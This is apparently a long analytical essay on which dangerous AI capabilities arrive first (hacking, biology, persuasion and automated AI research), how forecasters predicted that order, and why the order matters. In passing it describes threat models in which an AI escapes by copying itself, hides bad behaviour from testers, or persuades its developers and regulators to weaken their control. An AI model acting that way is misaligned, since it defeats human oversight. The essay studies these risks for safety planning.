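Many of the most informative tests would be unethical, such as lying to strangers about being a rape victim, trying to swing a real election or manipulating a minister. A manipulator would do these things, so ethical experiments may understate what AI could achieve. AISI also doesn't allow Hackenburg and colleagues to share most transcripts from their experiments, partly because someone could use them to train a more persuasive model.

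### Training the skill and noticing its arrival

If AI first masters tasks with quick, reliable checks, these problems should slow its progress in persuasion. But they affect some kinds of persuasion much more than others. Hackenburg and colleagues paid participants about £12 an hour, so a 14-minute conversation cost roughly £2.80. At that price, a million practice conversations would cost less than £3 million, which a leading AI company could easily afford. Each conversation would give a noisy score, but training can average over many scores.

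Simon describes a study by AISI and others in which more than 42,000 people in Britain discussed politics with 19 models. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its persuasiveness more than making it larger did. Tailoring the arguments to each person made little difference.

Training a model to earn a friend's trust over a year, or to lead a political movement, is harder than training it to win a short argument. The model would get one score after many months, and that score would depend on much besides what the model did. Developers could have models practise on other models, but those may not react as people do. AI will therefore probably keep improving faster at winning short arguments than at gaining lasting influence.

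AI had matched expert persuaders in a test by early 2026, before any company was known to have an AI that could replace its programmers. There is no good evidence that AI persuasion has had a large effect in the real world. Superhuman persuasion in the broad sense could still come before or after fully automated research. In December, after METR's report on the acceleration at Anthropic, Linch considered it somewhat less likely than before that persuasion would come first.

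AI could also shift public opinion slightly without anyone noticing, since polls can't reliably detect a one-point change and nobody knows how people would have voted without AI. Linch instead looks at how much industries that depend on persuasion use AI. Software companies adopted AI very quickly once it became good at programming, but adoption in persuasion-heavy industries looks no faster than in other office work. Sales teams handing whole customer relationships to AI would be stronger evidence of professional-level persuasion than another survey experiment.

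Covert persuasion by a popular chatbot would be easier to catch, because it has to appear in what the chatbot writes. Velez and colleagues suggest that independent auditors regularly ask chatbots the same questions and check whether the answers become more political. They also want researchers to measure both how well persuasive messages work and how often they reach people in ordinary use. These audits could catch a company that changed its chatbot's instructions for everyone, but they would probably miss an AI system trying to persuade one person in private.

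## How well did forecasters predict the order?

Forecasters have been better at predicting the order in which AI would gain dangerous capabilities than at predicting the dates. Some expected hacking to cause trouble before biological weapons did, and it has. But experts badly misjudged how soon AI would do research mathematics and answer difficult questions about viruses. Few forecasters applied the same standard to every capability when defining its arrival, so even their successes are hard to score.

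### Hacking before bioterrorism

Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), made the clearest prediction about order. When the scenario came out in April 2025, he predicted in *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that AI would scare people with hacking before it scared them with bioterrorism. He gave three reasons: AI was improving especially quickly at coding, hacking needs no laboratory supplies, and there are more hackers than would-be terrorists.

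AI companies became concerned about biological misuse before hacking, and Anthropic and OpenAI were already taking precautions against it by July 2025. But actual misuse has followed the order Alexander expected, with hacking first. Hackers have used AI to spy and apparently to breach government networks, while no AI-enabled biological attack is publicly known.

Alexander's first two reasons have held up well. AI has improved at hacking and programming at similar speeds, and the novices in Active Site's laboratory trial mostly failed with or without AI. His third reason concerns how many people would misuse AI rather than what AI can do, but it could still determine which harm comes first. If AI gave 10,000 hackers and 10 would-be bioterrorists the same 1% chance of success each year, there would be, on average, 100 successful break-ins a year but only one biological attack every ten years.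 Real-world harms could therefore arrive in the order Alexander predicted even if AI were no better at hacking than at biology.

Official forecasts from the same period are harder to score. The NCSC judged that, up to 2027, AI would "almost certainly" continue to make parts of hacking more effective. That was correct, but almost any rate of progress would have made it so.

### The numbers in AI 2027

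Other parts of *AI 2027* are much more precise. The supplement *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) gives numerical forecasts of the hacking skill of the leading American company's best model and of how much AI would speed up research at that company.

| Date | Score on Cybench | Hacking horizon | Speed-up of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 40% | 10 minutes | 1.05 times |
| December 2025 | 80% | 50 minutes | 1.3 times |
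| December 2026 | 100% | 5 hours | 2 times |
| April 2027 | – | 24 hours | 5 times |
| August 2027 | – | 400 hours | 25 times |
| December 2027 | – | 200,000 hours | 1,000 times |

Dean's hacking horizon is the length of task that AI completes half the time, measured by how long a team of five top professionals would need. Five hours on his scale is therefore 25 person-hours of expert work. He got the five-hour figure from Cybench, a set of 40 problems from professional hacking competitions. The fastest human team took 25 hours to solve the hardest problem, and he divided that by five because real hacking involves more dead ends than a competition.

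Cybench would be too easy to measure progress in hacking after 2026, so Dean assumed that hacking skill and the speed-up of AI research were "highly correlated" and used his forecast of the speed-up to extend his forecast of hacking skill. Because the later rows depend on that assumption, we can't use them to infer which capability he would have expected to advance faster.

The forecasts in the early rows look accurate so far. The best Cybench score at the end of 2025 was 82%, although Dean's forecast allowed the AI ten attempts at each problem and the published score may not be based on ten. No published test uses his scale for 2026, but a model that can take over a well-protected simulated network in every run is probably not far below the level he forecast. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled is close to his figure for research, though the two measure slightly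 different things.

In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's quantitative predictions with events and found that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who both co-wrote the scenario, revised this to about 75% in July. In the scenario, AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. If progress runs at a constant 65% of the predicted pace from April 2025, this would instead happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. At 75%, it would happen between about August 2027 and December 2028.

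The average leaves out differences between capabilities that matter for the order. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario, judged that bioweapon-related skills were on track and that AI was already a very strong assistant to human hackers, though its skill at hacking alone was unclear. But AI's contribution to research was behind the forecast, mainly because the group had lowered its estimate of where that contribution stood in early 2025. The blog Second Thoughts noted that, by the group's own scoring, the contribution had reached only 17% of the predicted level. In early 2026, the dangerous capabilities therefore seemed to have a longer lead over automated research than the scenario had given them. METR's report in November suggested that the lead had since shrunk.

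A pace of 65% or 75% is also less of a failure than it sounds, because Alexander had advised readers in *Introducing AI 2027* to treat the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities. By April 2026, an independent scorecard, *AI 2027 Tracker*, rated 27 of the 53 predictions it tracked as confirmed, ahead or on track, and four as behind. Most of the others were still emerging or too early to test.

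### What AI researchers expected in 2023

AI researchers as a group expected slower progress. In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports when respondents thought each of 39 tasks would have a 50% chance of being feasible. A task counted as feasible if one of the best-equipped laboratories could get AI to do it within a year of deciding to try.

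Respondents expected AI to build a payment website from scratch, and to download and improve a language model, by 2028. They expected it to find and repair a security flaw in widely used software within ten years. They then expected it to replicate a machine-learning paper by 2035, wire a new house by 2040, write a top-quality paper in machine learning, their own field, by 2042, prove theorems good enough for the best mathematics journals by 2045, and solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, by 2050.

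The respondents were right to put ordinary programming first, but they badly misplaced mathematics. Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem, in November 2026, three years after the survey rather than the 27 years forecast. The match is not exact, because the question required AI to work without further human help and Alpöge guided the early stages. But the respondents expected AI to direct machine-learning research and robots to wire houses before AI contributed to a proof like this. People still direct machine-learning research, and apparently no robot can wire a house yet.

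They also seem to have underestimated how early their own work would be automated. Grace and colleagues asked 774 of them about jobs, including AI researcher, and invited them to name one that would be among the last to become fully automatable. The most common category of answer was computing and mathematics, with 91 suggestions, ahead of science and healthcare. Respondents may have named the work they knew best. Chan and colleagues argue instead that AI research will be automated before most other work. No company has yet replaced its researchers, so we don't yet know who is right about the whole job, but AI already does a substantial share of the tasks.

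The survey's dates are unreliable because they depended heavily on how the questions were worded. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would be better and cheaper than people at every task, the combined answer was 2047, but it was 2116 when they asked about every occupation. The expected wait for the task milestone rose from 17 years to 34 when they asked for the probability of success by a given year instead of the year for a given probability. The survey also got the order wrong, even though wording should affect the order less than the dates because it should shift many milestones in the same direction.

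More recent panels have made similar errors about programming. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of a set of hard coding problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of the problems in a recent version of the set.

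### Two opposite mistakes about biology

The institute also surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with excellent forecasting records. It asked when AI would match the best of five teams of virologists on SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which covers solving problems with virus experiments. Most participants expected this to happen after 2030. But *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025, a few months after the survey.

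The mistake mattered because the same experts thought this skill would be dangerous. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top team. It is unclear whether they would still give that answer now that we know a model can pass this test without clearly helping novices in a laboratory.

Forecasters and experts made the opposite mistake about laboratory work, expecting AI to help the novices in Active Site's trial far more than it did. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, the institute surveyed 30 highly accurate forecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists before the trial's results were known.

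Taken together, these forecasts predicted that AI would answer written virology questions later than it did and give practical help earlier than it did. People who thought of biology as one capability would have found it hard to get both right. A biologist who can both answer a question and do the experiment may assume that a machine will acquire the two skills together.

### Comparing capabilities directly

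AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, surveyed 421 people around the start of 2025. The survey is one of the few forecasts to compare several dangerous capabilities at once. Most participants with AI experience were early in their careers, and half of all participants expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the participants' median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the results.

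| Test | Subject | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Hacking | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Programming | 88% | 81% |
| RE-Bench (human expert = 1) | AI research | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 40% | 41% |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer | 60% | 73% |

The forecasts for AI research and mathematics were almost exactly right. But AI improved much faster at hacking than participants expected and somewhat more slowly at programming, so hacking gained on programming, which was expected to lead. Few of the participants who explained their hacking forecasts had extended the existing trend, and many thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores because these might attract scrutiny.

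Participants also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating in each of four areas during 2025. The median forecasts were 65% for model autonomy, which included the ability to improve itself, 60% for hacking, 40% for persuasion, and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised three of the ratings and dropped persuasion from its framework, so that question had no answer. On the other three, the median forecasts had an average squared error of 0.26, where 0 is perfect. Answering 50% to every question would have done about as well, with an error of 0.25, but three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill.

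The survey also tested the order unevenly, because hacking and autonomy only had to rise from "low" to "medium", while persuasion and biology had to rise from "medium" to "high". Participants may have ranked biology last because it had to reach a higher rating. They did not expect AI to give non-experts meaningful help with biological threats, and Epoch AI counts this as a mistake. But OpenAI first raised its biology rating as a precaution, so they may have misjudged the company's caution more than the capability.

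The Shanghai AI Laboratory found a different order in July 2025, when it tested many leading models for its report *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. It sorted the models into green, yellow (warning) and red zones for each capability. Most models were in the yellow zone for persuasion, but none were there for hacking or AI research. For biology, the laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone.

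The laboratory was measuring current models, not forecasting, but a reader could easily have concluded that persuasion would become dangerous first. Seventeen months later, AI has had clearer real-world effects in hacking and AI research than in persuasion, even though it now beats professional canvassers in text conversations. The most likely explanation is that the laboratory's warning lines were not equally hard to reach, since changing a volunteer's opinion in a chat is much easier than taking over a company's network.

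### Will AI replace the best researchers in 2027?

The most important current forecast comes from Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project. On 10 November 2026 all of them predicted that the Superhuman AI Researcher, which can replace a company's best researchers, would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. If so, most of the capabilities still missing would arrive within about a year of one another, and only hacking would have arrived long before automated research.

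Three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected the Superhuman AI Researcher soonest, had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. METR's report on Anthropic was the main reason for the change. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, as METR estimated, the AI-driven pace is 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the old rate. That is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In the group's own model, the chance of such a pace by November had been less than 4%.

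Lifland and colleagues then tried several methods. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research taste (its skill at choosing what to try) in a straight line gave July or September 2027. Extending the share of Anthropic's research that AI does gave late 2027, and extending staff's own reports of their productivity gave mid-2028. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate, the median date was February 2027.

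This agreement is weaker support than it appears to be, because most of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on data from the same company. Several things could make the forecast wrong:

- **METR's estimate could be too high.** METR would not have been surprised by an overall pace of 1.3 times the old rate. If AI caused 80% of that increase, the AI-driven pace would be only about 1.24. If the true pace is 1.9 but AI caused half the increase, it would be 1.45.
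- **The trend could slow down.** Computing power for experiments could run short, or AI could improve more slowly at setting research directions than at well-specified tasks.
- **Researchers may overestimate how much AI helps them.** This would affect the methods that use their reports.
- **The new methods may be no better than the old one.** Lifland and colleagues published quickly, acknowledged that there might be errors, and reached no firm conclusion about why their earlier model had failed.

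The group's dates have also moved in both directions. While the team was writing *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo's median for an intelligence explosion slipped from 2027 to 2028. In early 2026 he expected full automation of coding, an easier milestone, in 2029, and a few months later he moved that date to 2028. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reports that the forecasting group Sentinel also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028. These revisions respond to real evidence, but the dates have changed so often that they could easily change again.

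### Why dates are harder than order

Many of the predicted dates were far off. Experts' dates were at least five years too late for virology, about five years too late for hard coding problems and more than twenty years too late for a famous mathematical problem. But forecasters expected too much of AI in the laboratory, and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred during most of its first year.

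Short forecasts that extend a measured trend have done better. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a team that used the trend in programming scores in early 2025 to predict a score of 87% for early 2026, which proved largely correct. But this method requires an existing test, and it can miss sudden improvements, as the UK AI Security Institute found when two models exceeded its trend for hacking.

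The order in which capabilities arrive can be easier to predict than their dates, because errors that shift every date in the same direction tend to cancel out. Suppose a forecaster expects one capability in 2027 and another in 2028, and her error for each date has a standard deviation of two years. She gets the order right 64% of the time if the two errors are unrelated, and 87% of the time if they have a correlation of 0.9. AI capabilities tend to improve together, so a forecaster who expects all of them too late may still get the order right. Errors cancel least when fields improve for different reasons, which is probably why so many researchers put mathematics in the wrong place in the order.

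### Would the task features have done better?

A forecaster who looked only at the features of each task would probably have predicted the order better than the experts did. Mathematical proofs are digital and a computer can check them, so they should come before wiring a house. Written virology questions are short and draw on plenty of published knowledge, so they should come long before practical laboratory skill. Hacking has nearly the same advantages as programming, so it should not lag far behind. The experts got each of these comparisons at least partly wrong.

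The features predict progress in persuasion less clearly. Feedback on persuasion is noisy and delayed, which suggests slow progress, yet AI beat professional persuaders before it could replace programmers. The features work better if we apply them to a 14-minute text conversation, which is short, digital and easy to repeat, rather than to persuasion as a whole. But almost any rule can look successful if we choose how finely to divide a capability after seeing the results.

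Hindsight is a problem for the whole comparison. Wei proposed his rule about easily checked tasks after AI had solved many of them. In 2023, few people could have known how much companies would rely on training models with automatic scoring. To predict the order, the survey respondents would have needed to foresee this training method as well as understand the tasks.

Alexander's prediction is the best evidence that forecasters can use task features to predict the order in advance. Two of his three reasons, progress in coding and not needing laboratory supplies, are essentially task features, and he published them before most of the events that supported his prediction. But one successful prediction could be luck, and he couldn't get dates from the features. A forecaster might use them to predict that AI will learn to run experiments before it learns to choose a research programme, but not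 whether the gap will be six months or ten years.

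## Why does the order matter?

Each dangerous capability affects how well people can deal with the next one. AI that hacks at an expert level can push governments to write rules and companies to repair their software, but it can also help thieves steal the models that will later automate research. If AI made biological attacks easy before other dangers had put governments on alert, few defences would be ready. Persuasive AI, if it came early, could influence later decisions about AI. If automated AI research came first, the other capabilities could follow too quickly for anyone to prepare for them one by one.

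Hacking is the only starting point we can check against events. AI systems broke into real organisations while people were still directing AI research, and before any known AI-assisted biological attack. The other orders are still partly hypothetical.

### Hacking first: a rehearsal for governments

In April 2025 Scott Alexander argued on Astral Codex Ten that AI hacking would force governments to face hard questions about AI security. Some rules might then already be in place by the time AI could produce biological weapons. To prevent AI-enabled break-ins, officials have to find out what new models can do, hire people who can test them and decide who may use them. They could later do the same for models that are dangerously good at biology.

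Events in 2026 began much as Alexander expected. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and by early May the Trump administration, which had preferred light regulation, was considering stricter oversight. Uren (2026) reported that concern about AI hacking had apparently caused the shift. In early June the White House set up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. On 12 June, according to the law firm Paul Weiss, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't easily tell who was a foreign national, so it suspended access for everyone. Officials also stopped the public release of OpenAI's latest model, then lifted the restrictions on both companies at the end of the month.

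The government learned that it could stop a model within days, but it had no settled standard for deciding when to do so. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, worry that in the next crisis officials will either crack down or find they have no useful response left. They also think Mythos was in some ways an easy case. Software companies used a private version of the model to find and repair flaws, and a few weeks' head start may have been enough. Vaccines and stockpiles of protective equipment take far longer to prepare. Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy* similarly argues that giving defenders early access works unusually well against hacking, because attackers and the people who repair flaws use the same skill to find them.

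Governments could therefore wrongly conclude from their experience with hacking that a short delay is enough. But much of what they build would still be useful against a biological threat. A government that already employs skilled testers and has a way for companies to report dangerous results can respond sooner, even if the response has to be different. Experience with hacking helps governments notice and restrict dangerous models more than it helps them protect people from a virus.

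If AI hacking ability arrives first, the world's software may also end up more secure. A reader of *The AI Ad Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* commented that it would be great to have a superhuman AI hacker before AI gained other dangerous skills. People could use it to find and fix flaws, so a later AI system that turned against its developers would have fewer to exploit.

This works only where people install the repairs. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) points out that power grids and water systems can go without repairs for years or even decades, because operators can't switch them off or the company that wrote the software has closed. A later repair also can't protect data that spies have already copied. In early December the NSA, an American intelligence agency, warned that recent discoveries by AI companies threatened current encryption and that adversaries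 were already collecting encrypted data to read later.

The rehearsal was also short. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reported in August that scientists broadly expected hacking skills like those of Mythos to spread within months, partly through open models. Those skills had spread by November.

### Stealing a model before and after it can do research

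Hacking also threatens AI companies. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. How much the thief gains depends on whether the model can already automate AI research.

Suppose a leading company's models improve by 10 points a year on some scale and a rival's by 5. If the rival steals the leader's best model, it catches up at once, but a year later it is 5 points behind. If the stolen model can do AI research, the rival might improve by nearly 10 points a year and stay close to the leader, as long as it has enough computing power. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) warns that thieves could use such a model to build more powerful ones without first recruiting skilled researchers. Such a model could also keep improving if it escaped by copying itself onto other computers, and might become extremely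 dangerous only months or years later.

Attackers therefore have expert AI hacking before the leading AI companies are secure, and those companies may soon have models that are much more valuable to steal. RAND grades protection against the theft of model weights from 1 to 5. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report of 4 December in which two people familiar with the matter placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below level 3. Level 3 should keep out criminal gangs but not skilled hackers working for a government.

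Anthropic objected that RAND made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But in its August risk report, Anthropic said that its safeguards did not cover sophisticated insiders or states using chains of previously unknown flaws, and that no leading developer met that standard.

AI companies can use their best hacking models to search their own systems before anyone else has those models. This important advantage should help with software flaws, but it does much less about a dishonest employee or a careless supplier. Just Security reports that at least one group gained unauthorised access to Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. Clymer and colleagues expected that protecting AI software from the most capable attackers would take years. If research automation is only a year or two away, a company that starts now may not finish in time.

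A lab that secured its weights could still lose its algorithmic secrets, meaning the methods for building a model. Dean treats the two kinds of theft separately in his security forecast for *AI 2027*. Stealing a large model's weights requires copying an enormous file, but an employee could explain a new training method in a conversation.

Rivals can also copy some of a model's skills through distillation, which means asking it a very large number of questions and training their own model on the answers. In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models in millions of exchanges. But distillation requires access to the model, so a company that kept its best automated AI researcher for internal use would be safe from distillation by its customers, though not from theft.

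### Sabotage between states

A government that fears a rival's AI project might try to sabotage it instead of copying it. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage already restrains the major powers, a situation they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to dominate the others with AI, the others have good reason to disable its project, because an AI that escaped control would threaten everyone and one that stayed under control could give that state overwhelming power.

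Hendrycks and colleagues describe increasingly aggressive steps a state could take. It could start by spying on researchers' phones and messages. It could then secretly spoil a training run or make computer chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack a data centre's computers or power supply, then bomb the data centre, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. Training runs often go wrong for ordinary reasons, so the victim might mistake secret sabotage for bad luck.

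The order in which capabilities arrive affects which of these steps a state can take. If AI masters hacking well before it automates research, a worried government has time to slow a rival's project without killing anyone. If research accelerates first and the government notices late, it may believe that only a military strike would work in time. Alexander imagines the United States on course to reach superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly everything) three months before China. China might then consider attacking American data centres, or the two countries might agree to develop AI together.

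But hidden sabotage is a poor deterrent. A government that blames a failed training run on a software bug learns nothing about its rival's determination. If it does suspect an attack, it may blame the wrong country, because AI could make attacks harder to trace. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this problem and warn that it could lead to a serious conflict between great powers.

"Superintelligence Strategy" suggests that states explain in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project, allow inspections and build data centres far from cities. These measures could make sabotage less likely to start a war, but governments have to negotiate them before a crisis. The early arrival of AI hacking gives governments more reason to negotiate. Just Security, for example, expected American control of Mythos to increase China's incentive to negotiate about AI security. But early hacking capabilities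 also encourage governments to race, since, as Alexander notes, few would agree to pause AI while a rival's automated hackers improved.

Better defence against theft also weakens deterrence by sabotage. A company that could keep out every foreign spy would be much safer from theft, but rival governments would lose their least violent way of stopping the company.

### Biology first: attack is faster than defence

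Chan and colleagues point out that AI can speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus then spreads by itself, while people have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine. This disadvantage is smaller for defence against hacking.

Suppose a new virus has infected 100 people and the total doubles every week. If a vaccine reaches everyone after 20 weeks, about 105 million people will already have been infected. If AI shortens the design work by four weeks, that number falls to about 6.6 million. Those people would still catch the virus during the 16 weeks needed for testing, manufacturing and vaccination. Real outbreaks usually slow down as people become immune or avoid one another, so the example exaggerates the totals, but it shows why equipment and factories that exist before an outbreak are so valuable.

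Daniel Paleka's essay *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument that a technology becomes catastrophic when many people have access to it, there is no adequate defence, and some of those people want to cause mass destruction. The danger lasts as long as all three conditions hold. If AI makes biological attacks easy in 2027 and good defences are ready in 2030, the world is exposed for three years. If the defences come first, it may never be exposed.

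A few people have wanted to cause mass destruction. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,000. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that AI could help a similar group do far more damage with a pathogen. Fear of retaliation, which may have helped prevent nuclear war, is unlikely to stop a group that doesn't expect or want to survive.

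This account may overstate the danger of early progress in biology. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that the models that could help an attacker also help scientists design vaccines and drugs, diagnose infections and watch for new pathogens. How much they help an attacker depends on the attacker's expertise and laboratory access, and on whether companies check orders for dangerous DNA. Restricting all biological AI would therefore also weaken defence.

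The benefits are real, but they arrive later than the danger. A company can release a model to the public in an afternoon, while a new vaccine factory takes years to build. A model's safeguards also have to be ready by the day it becomes dangerous, and Chan and colleagues think it would be especially bad if models gained biological skill before those safeguards existed. Some useful capabilities could arrive before the dangerous ones. In a March 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues suggest that if AI learned to forecast attacks before it learned to assist them, defenders would be better prepared at every later stage.

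The order in which AI capabilities are released matters as much as the order in which they are invented. Dangerous biological capabilities that arrive before automated AI research would pose less risk if only a few closely monitored models had them. The risk would be much greater if an open-weight model had them, since people can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

### Persuasion first: influencing the decisions about AI

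Companies, governments and voters have to decide how fast to automate AI research, how much to spend on safety and who may use the strongest models. If AI becomes extremely persuasive before they decide, whoever controls it can try to influence all of these choices, but if that happens afterwards, many of them will already be hard to reverse.

The persuader could be a company that wants weaker rules, a foreign government, or an AI system acting against its developers' wishes. An AI doesn't need robots or factories to persuade people. Alexander suggested that it could build public support for its plans to automate the economy before it had automated anything. But he also thought that *AI 2027* would end much the same way if extreme persuasion proved impossible, because the AI systems in the scenario have many other ways to gain influence.

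Only a few people may need persuading. If research accelerates very quickly, Alexander expects no time for public campaigns or new safety laws, so the outcome would depend on a company's leaders, its safety researchers and the rest of its staff. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) argue in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* that AI could lead the people who develop, supervise and regulate it to weaken their own control over it, but the eight experts they surveyed disagreed about how well this would work.

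There are good reasons to doubt that persuasion would have such large effects. AI has changed people's minds in experiments, but it hasn't clearly affected an election, and competing persuaders may cancel one another out. People can also use AI to check claims, find better evidence and notice when someone is misleading them. If AI gets better at explaining and arguing early on, it could help people make wiser decisions about AI.

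Which effect is stronger may depend on whether people have trustworthy AI advisers before they encounter manipulative ones. They may not correct a mistake in time, because manipulation is hard to notice. A company usually discovers a break-in eventually, but a minister misled by an AI may keep defending the resulting decision as her own. The case for worrying about persuasion first is weaker than the case for worrying about biology first, because we have so little evidence that AI can steer important decision-makers. But if it can, it may distort decisions meant to protect people from other dangers.

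### AI research first: Forethought's three paths

Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) compares three routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do nearly all the mental work people can. In a "silent" intelligence explosion, AI has only modest effects until a breakthrough rapidly accelerates AI research. In a "turbocharged economy", AI transforms many industries and sciences before AI research accelerates. On the "epistemics first" path, AI first changes how people find information, form beliefs and make decisions together.

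| Path | The world when AGI arrives | What to prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Silent intelligence explosion | Much like today's, with the same institutions | Ways to automate safety research, and perhaps a coordinated slowdown |
| Turbocharged economy | Richer but less settled, with AI a major political issue and perhaps different groups in power | Laws and technical standards for AI agents, and ways to stop a few people from gaining too much power |
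| Epistemics first | Better informed if people's AI tools are reliable, and misled if they aren't | Ways to measure which tools people can trust, and plans for large-scale cooperation |

On the silent path, people outside the leading companies get little practice with powerful AI before they meet systems far more capable than they are. Alexander describes the result as a data centre full of superintelligences in an otherwise unchanged world. He expects companies would probably release few new models during an intelligence explosion, because they would rather use their computing power to speed it up. The public might still be using a fairly ordinary chatbot while a much better system designed its own successor.

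Governments could miss the change too. When Clymer and colleagues wrote in 2025, the American and British government institutes that test AI models did so only before public release and could not track models that companies used internally. METR's work at Anthropic shows that outsiders can now study internal progress, but Anthropic agreed to that assessment and removed much of the evidence.

An intelligence explosion that goes completely unnoticed now seems unlikely, because AI hacking has already alarmed several governments and leading companies publish some figures on how much of their research AI does. A quieter version of the turbocharged economy is also possible, in which officials know that research is accelerating but have seen hardly any of its results. That is closer to the situation at the end of 2026.

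Automated research might also solve some of the problems it creates, because the same AI systems could work on safety and on defences against attack. Chan and colleagues add that even superhuman AI might not greatly speed up technology in general, since scientists would still have to run experiments, obtain unusual materials and comply with regulations. If so, there would be more time to adapt than the word "explosion" suggests.

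Both points are reasonable, but automation may speed up safety research less than research on making AI more capable. A program can check whether new training code runs faster. Checking whether a model is safe is much harder, especially if the model hides bad behaviour from its testers. In their March paper, Chan and colleagues give this as a reason capabilities might outrun safeguards.

Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, which might tempt its rivals to attack while they still could. If AI could automate AI research before it could hack at an expert level, those rivals would have fewer peaceful ways to find out how far the leader had got.

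### Why progress elsewhere could be late and then fast

If companies concentrate on automating AI research, as Paleka argues, the skills they neglect could arrive late and suddenly. He expects a year or two in which public models perform far below their potential on tasks unrelated to AI research, because nobody has tried hard to bring out what they can do.

Once research is automated, labour is no longer scarce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. In one set of tests, models used about 500,000 tokens on a research task of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million if the figure is off by a factor of ten in either direction. This assumes that an expert-level AI researcher would need about as much computing power to run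 as today's models. Even at the lowest estimate, a company that assigned 1% of this workforce to another skill would have the equivalent of 20,000 researchers working on it.

Hacking doesn't fit Paleka's pattern, because it improved as a by-product of the work on coding. Biology may not fit either, since Leicht and Phillips-Robins describe using AI for biological research as a top goal of the leading companies. Laboratory work would also remain slow no matter how many AI researchers a company had. The argument applies best to mostly digital skills that are far from coding and have attracted little investment, such as long-term persuasion.

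If Paleka is right about such skills, tests of public models could be falsely reassuring. A model might look harmless because nobody had trained it for a task, then become dangerous after a few weeks of effort. Long-term trends would also give little warning, because slow early progress would reflect a lack of attention rather than ability.

### How faster research shrinks the gaps

If AI progress speeds up, the later capabilities arrive closer together. The time between two arrivals is the amount of progress between them divided by the pace of progress. For example, two capabilities 24 months apart at the present pace would be 6 months apart at four times that pace. At ten times the pace, which Chan and colleagues think possible within about a year and a half of full automation, they would be 2.4 months apart.

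The gaps between capabilities keep shrinking if the pace of progress keeps rising. Suppose three capabilities are each 24 months apart at the present pace, and the pace starts doubling every six months when the first arrives. The second then arrives about eleven and a half months later, and the third less than five months after that.

Automated AI research could shorten the gaps between new dangerous capabilities, but the people who have to respond wouldn't speed up in the same way. Suppose a government needs 12 months to prepare for each new capability and can handle only one at a time. If capabilities arrive 24 months apart, it finishes each response a year before the next one arrives. If they arrive 6 months apart, the second has already existed for six months when the government finishes preparing for the first, and the third is just arriving. The government falls further behind with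 each new capability. It could avoid some of this delay by preparing for several dangers at once, but only if it started before they appeared.

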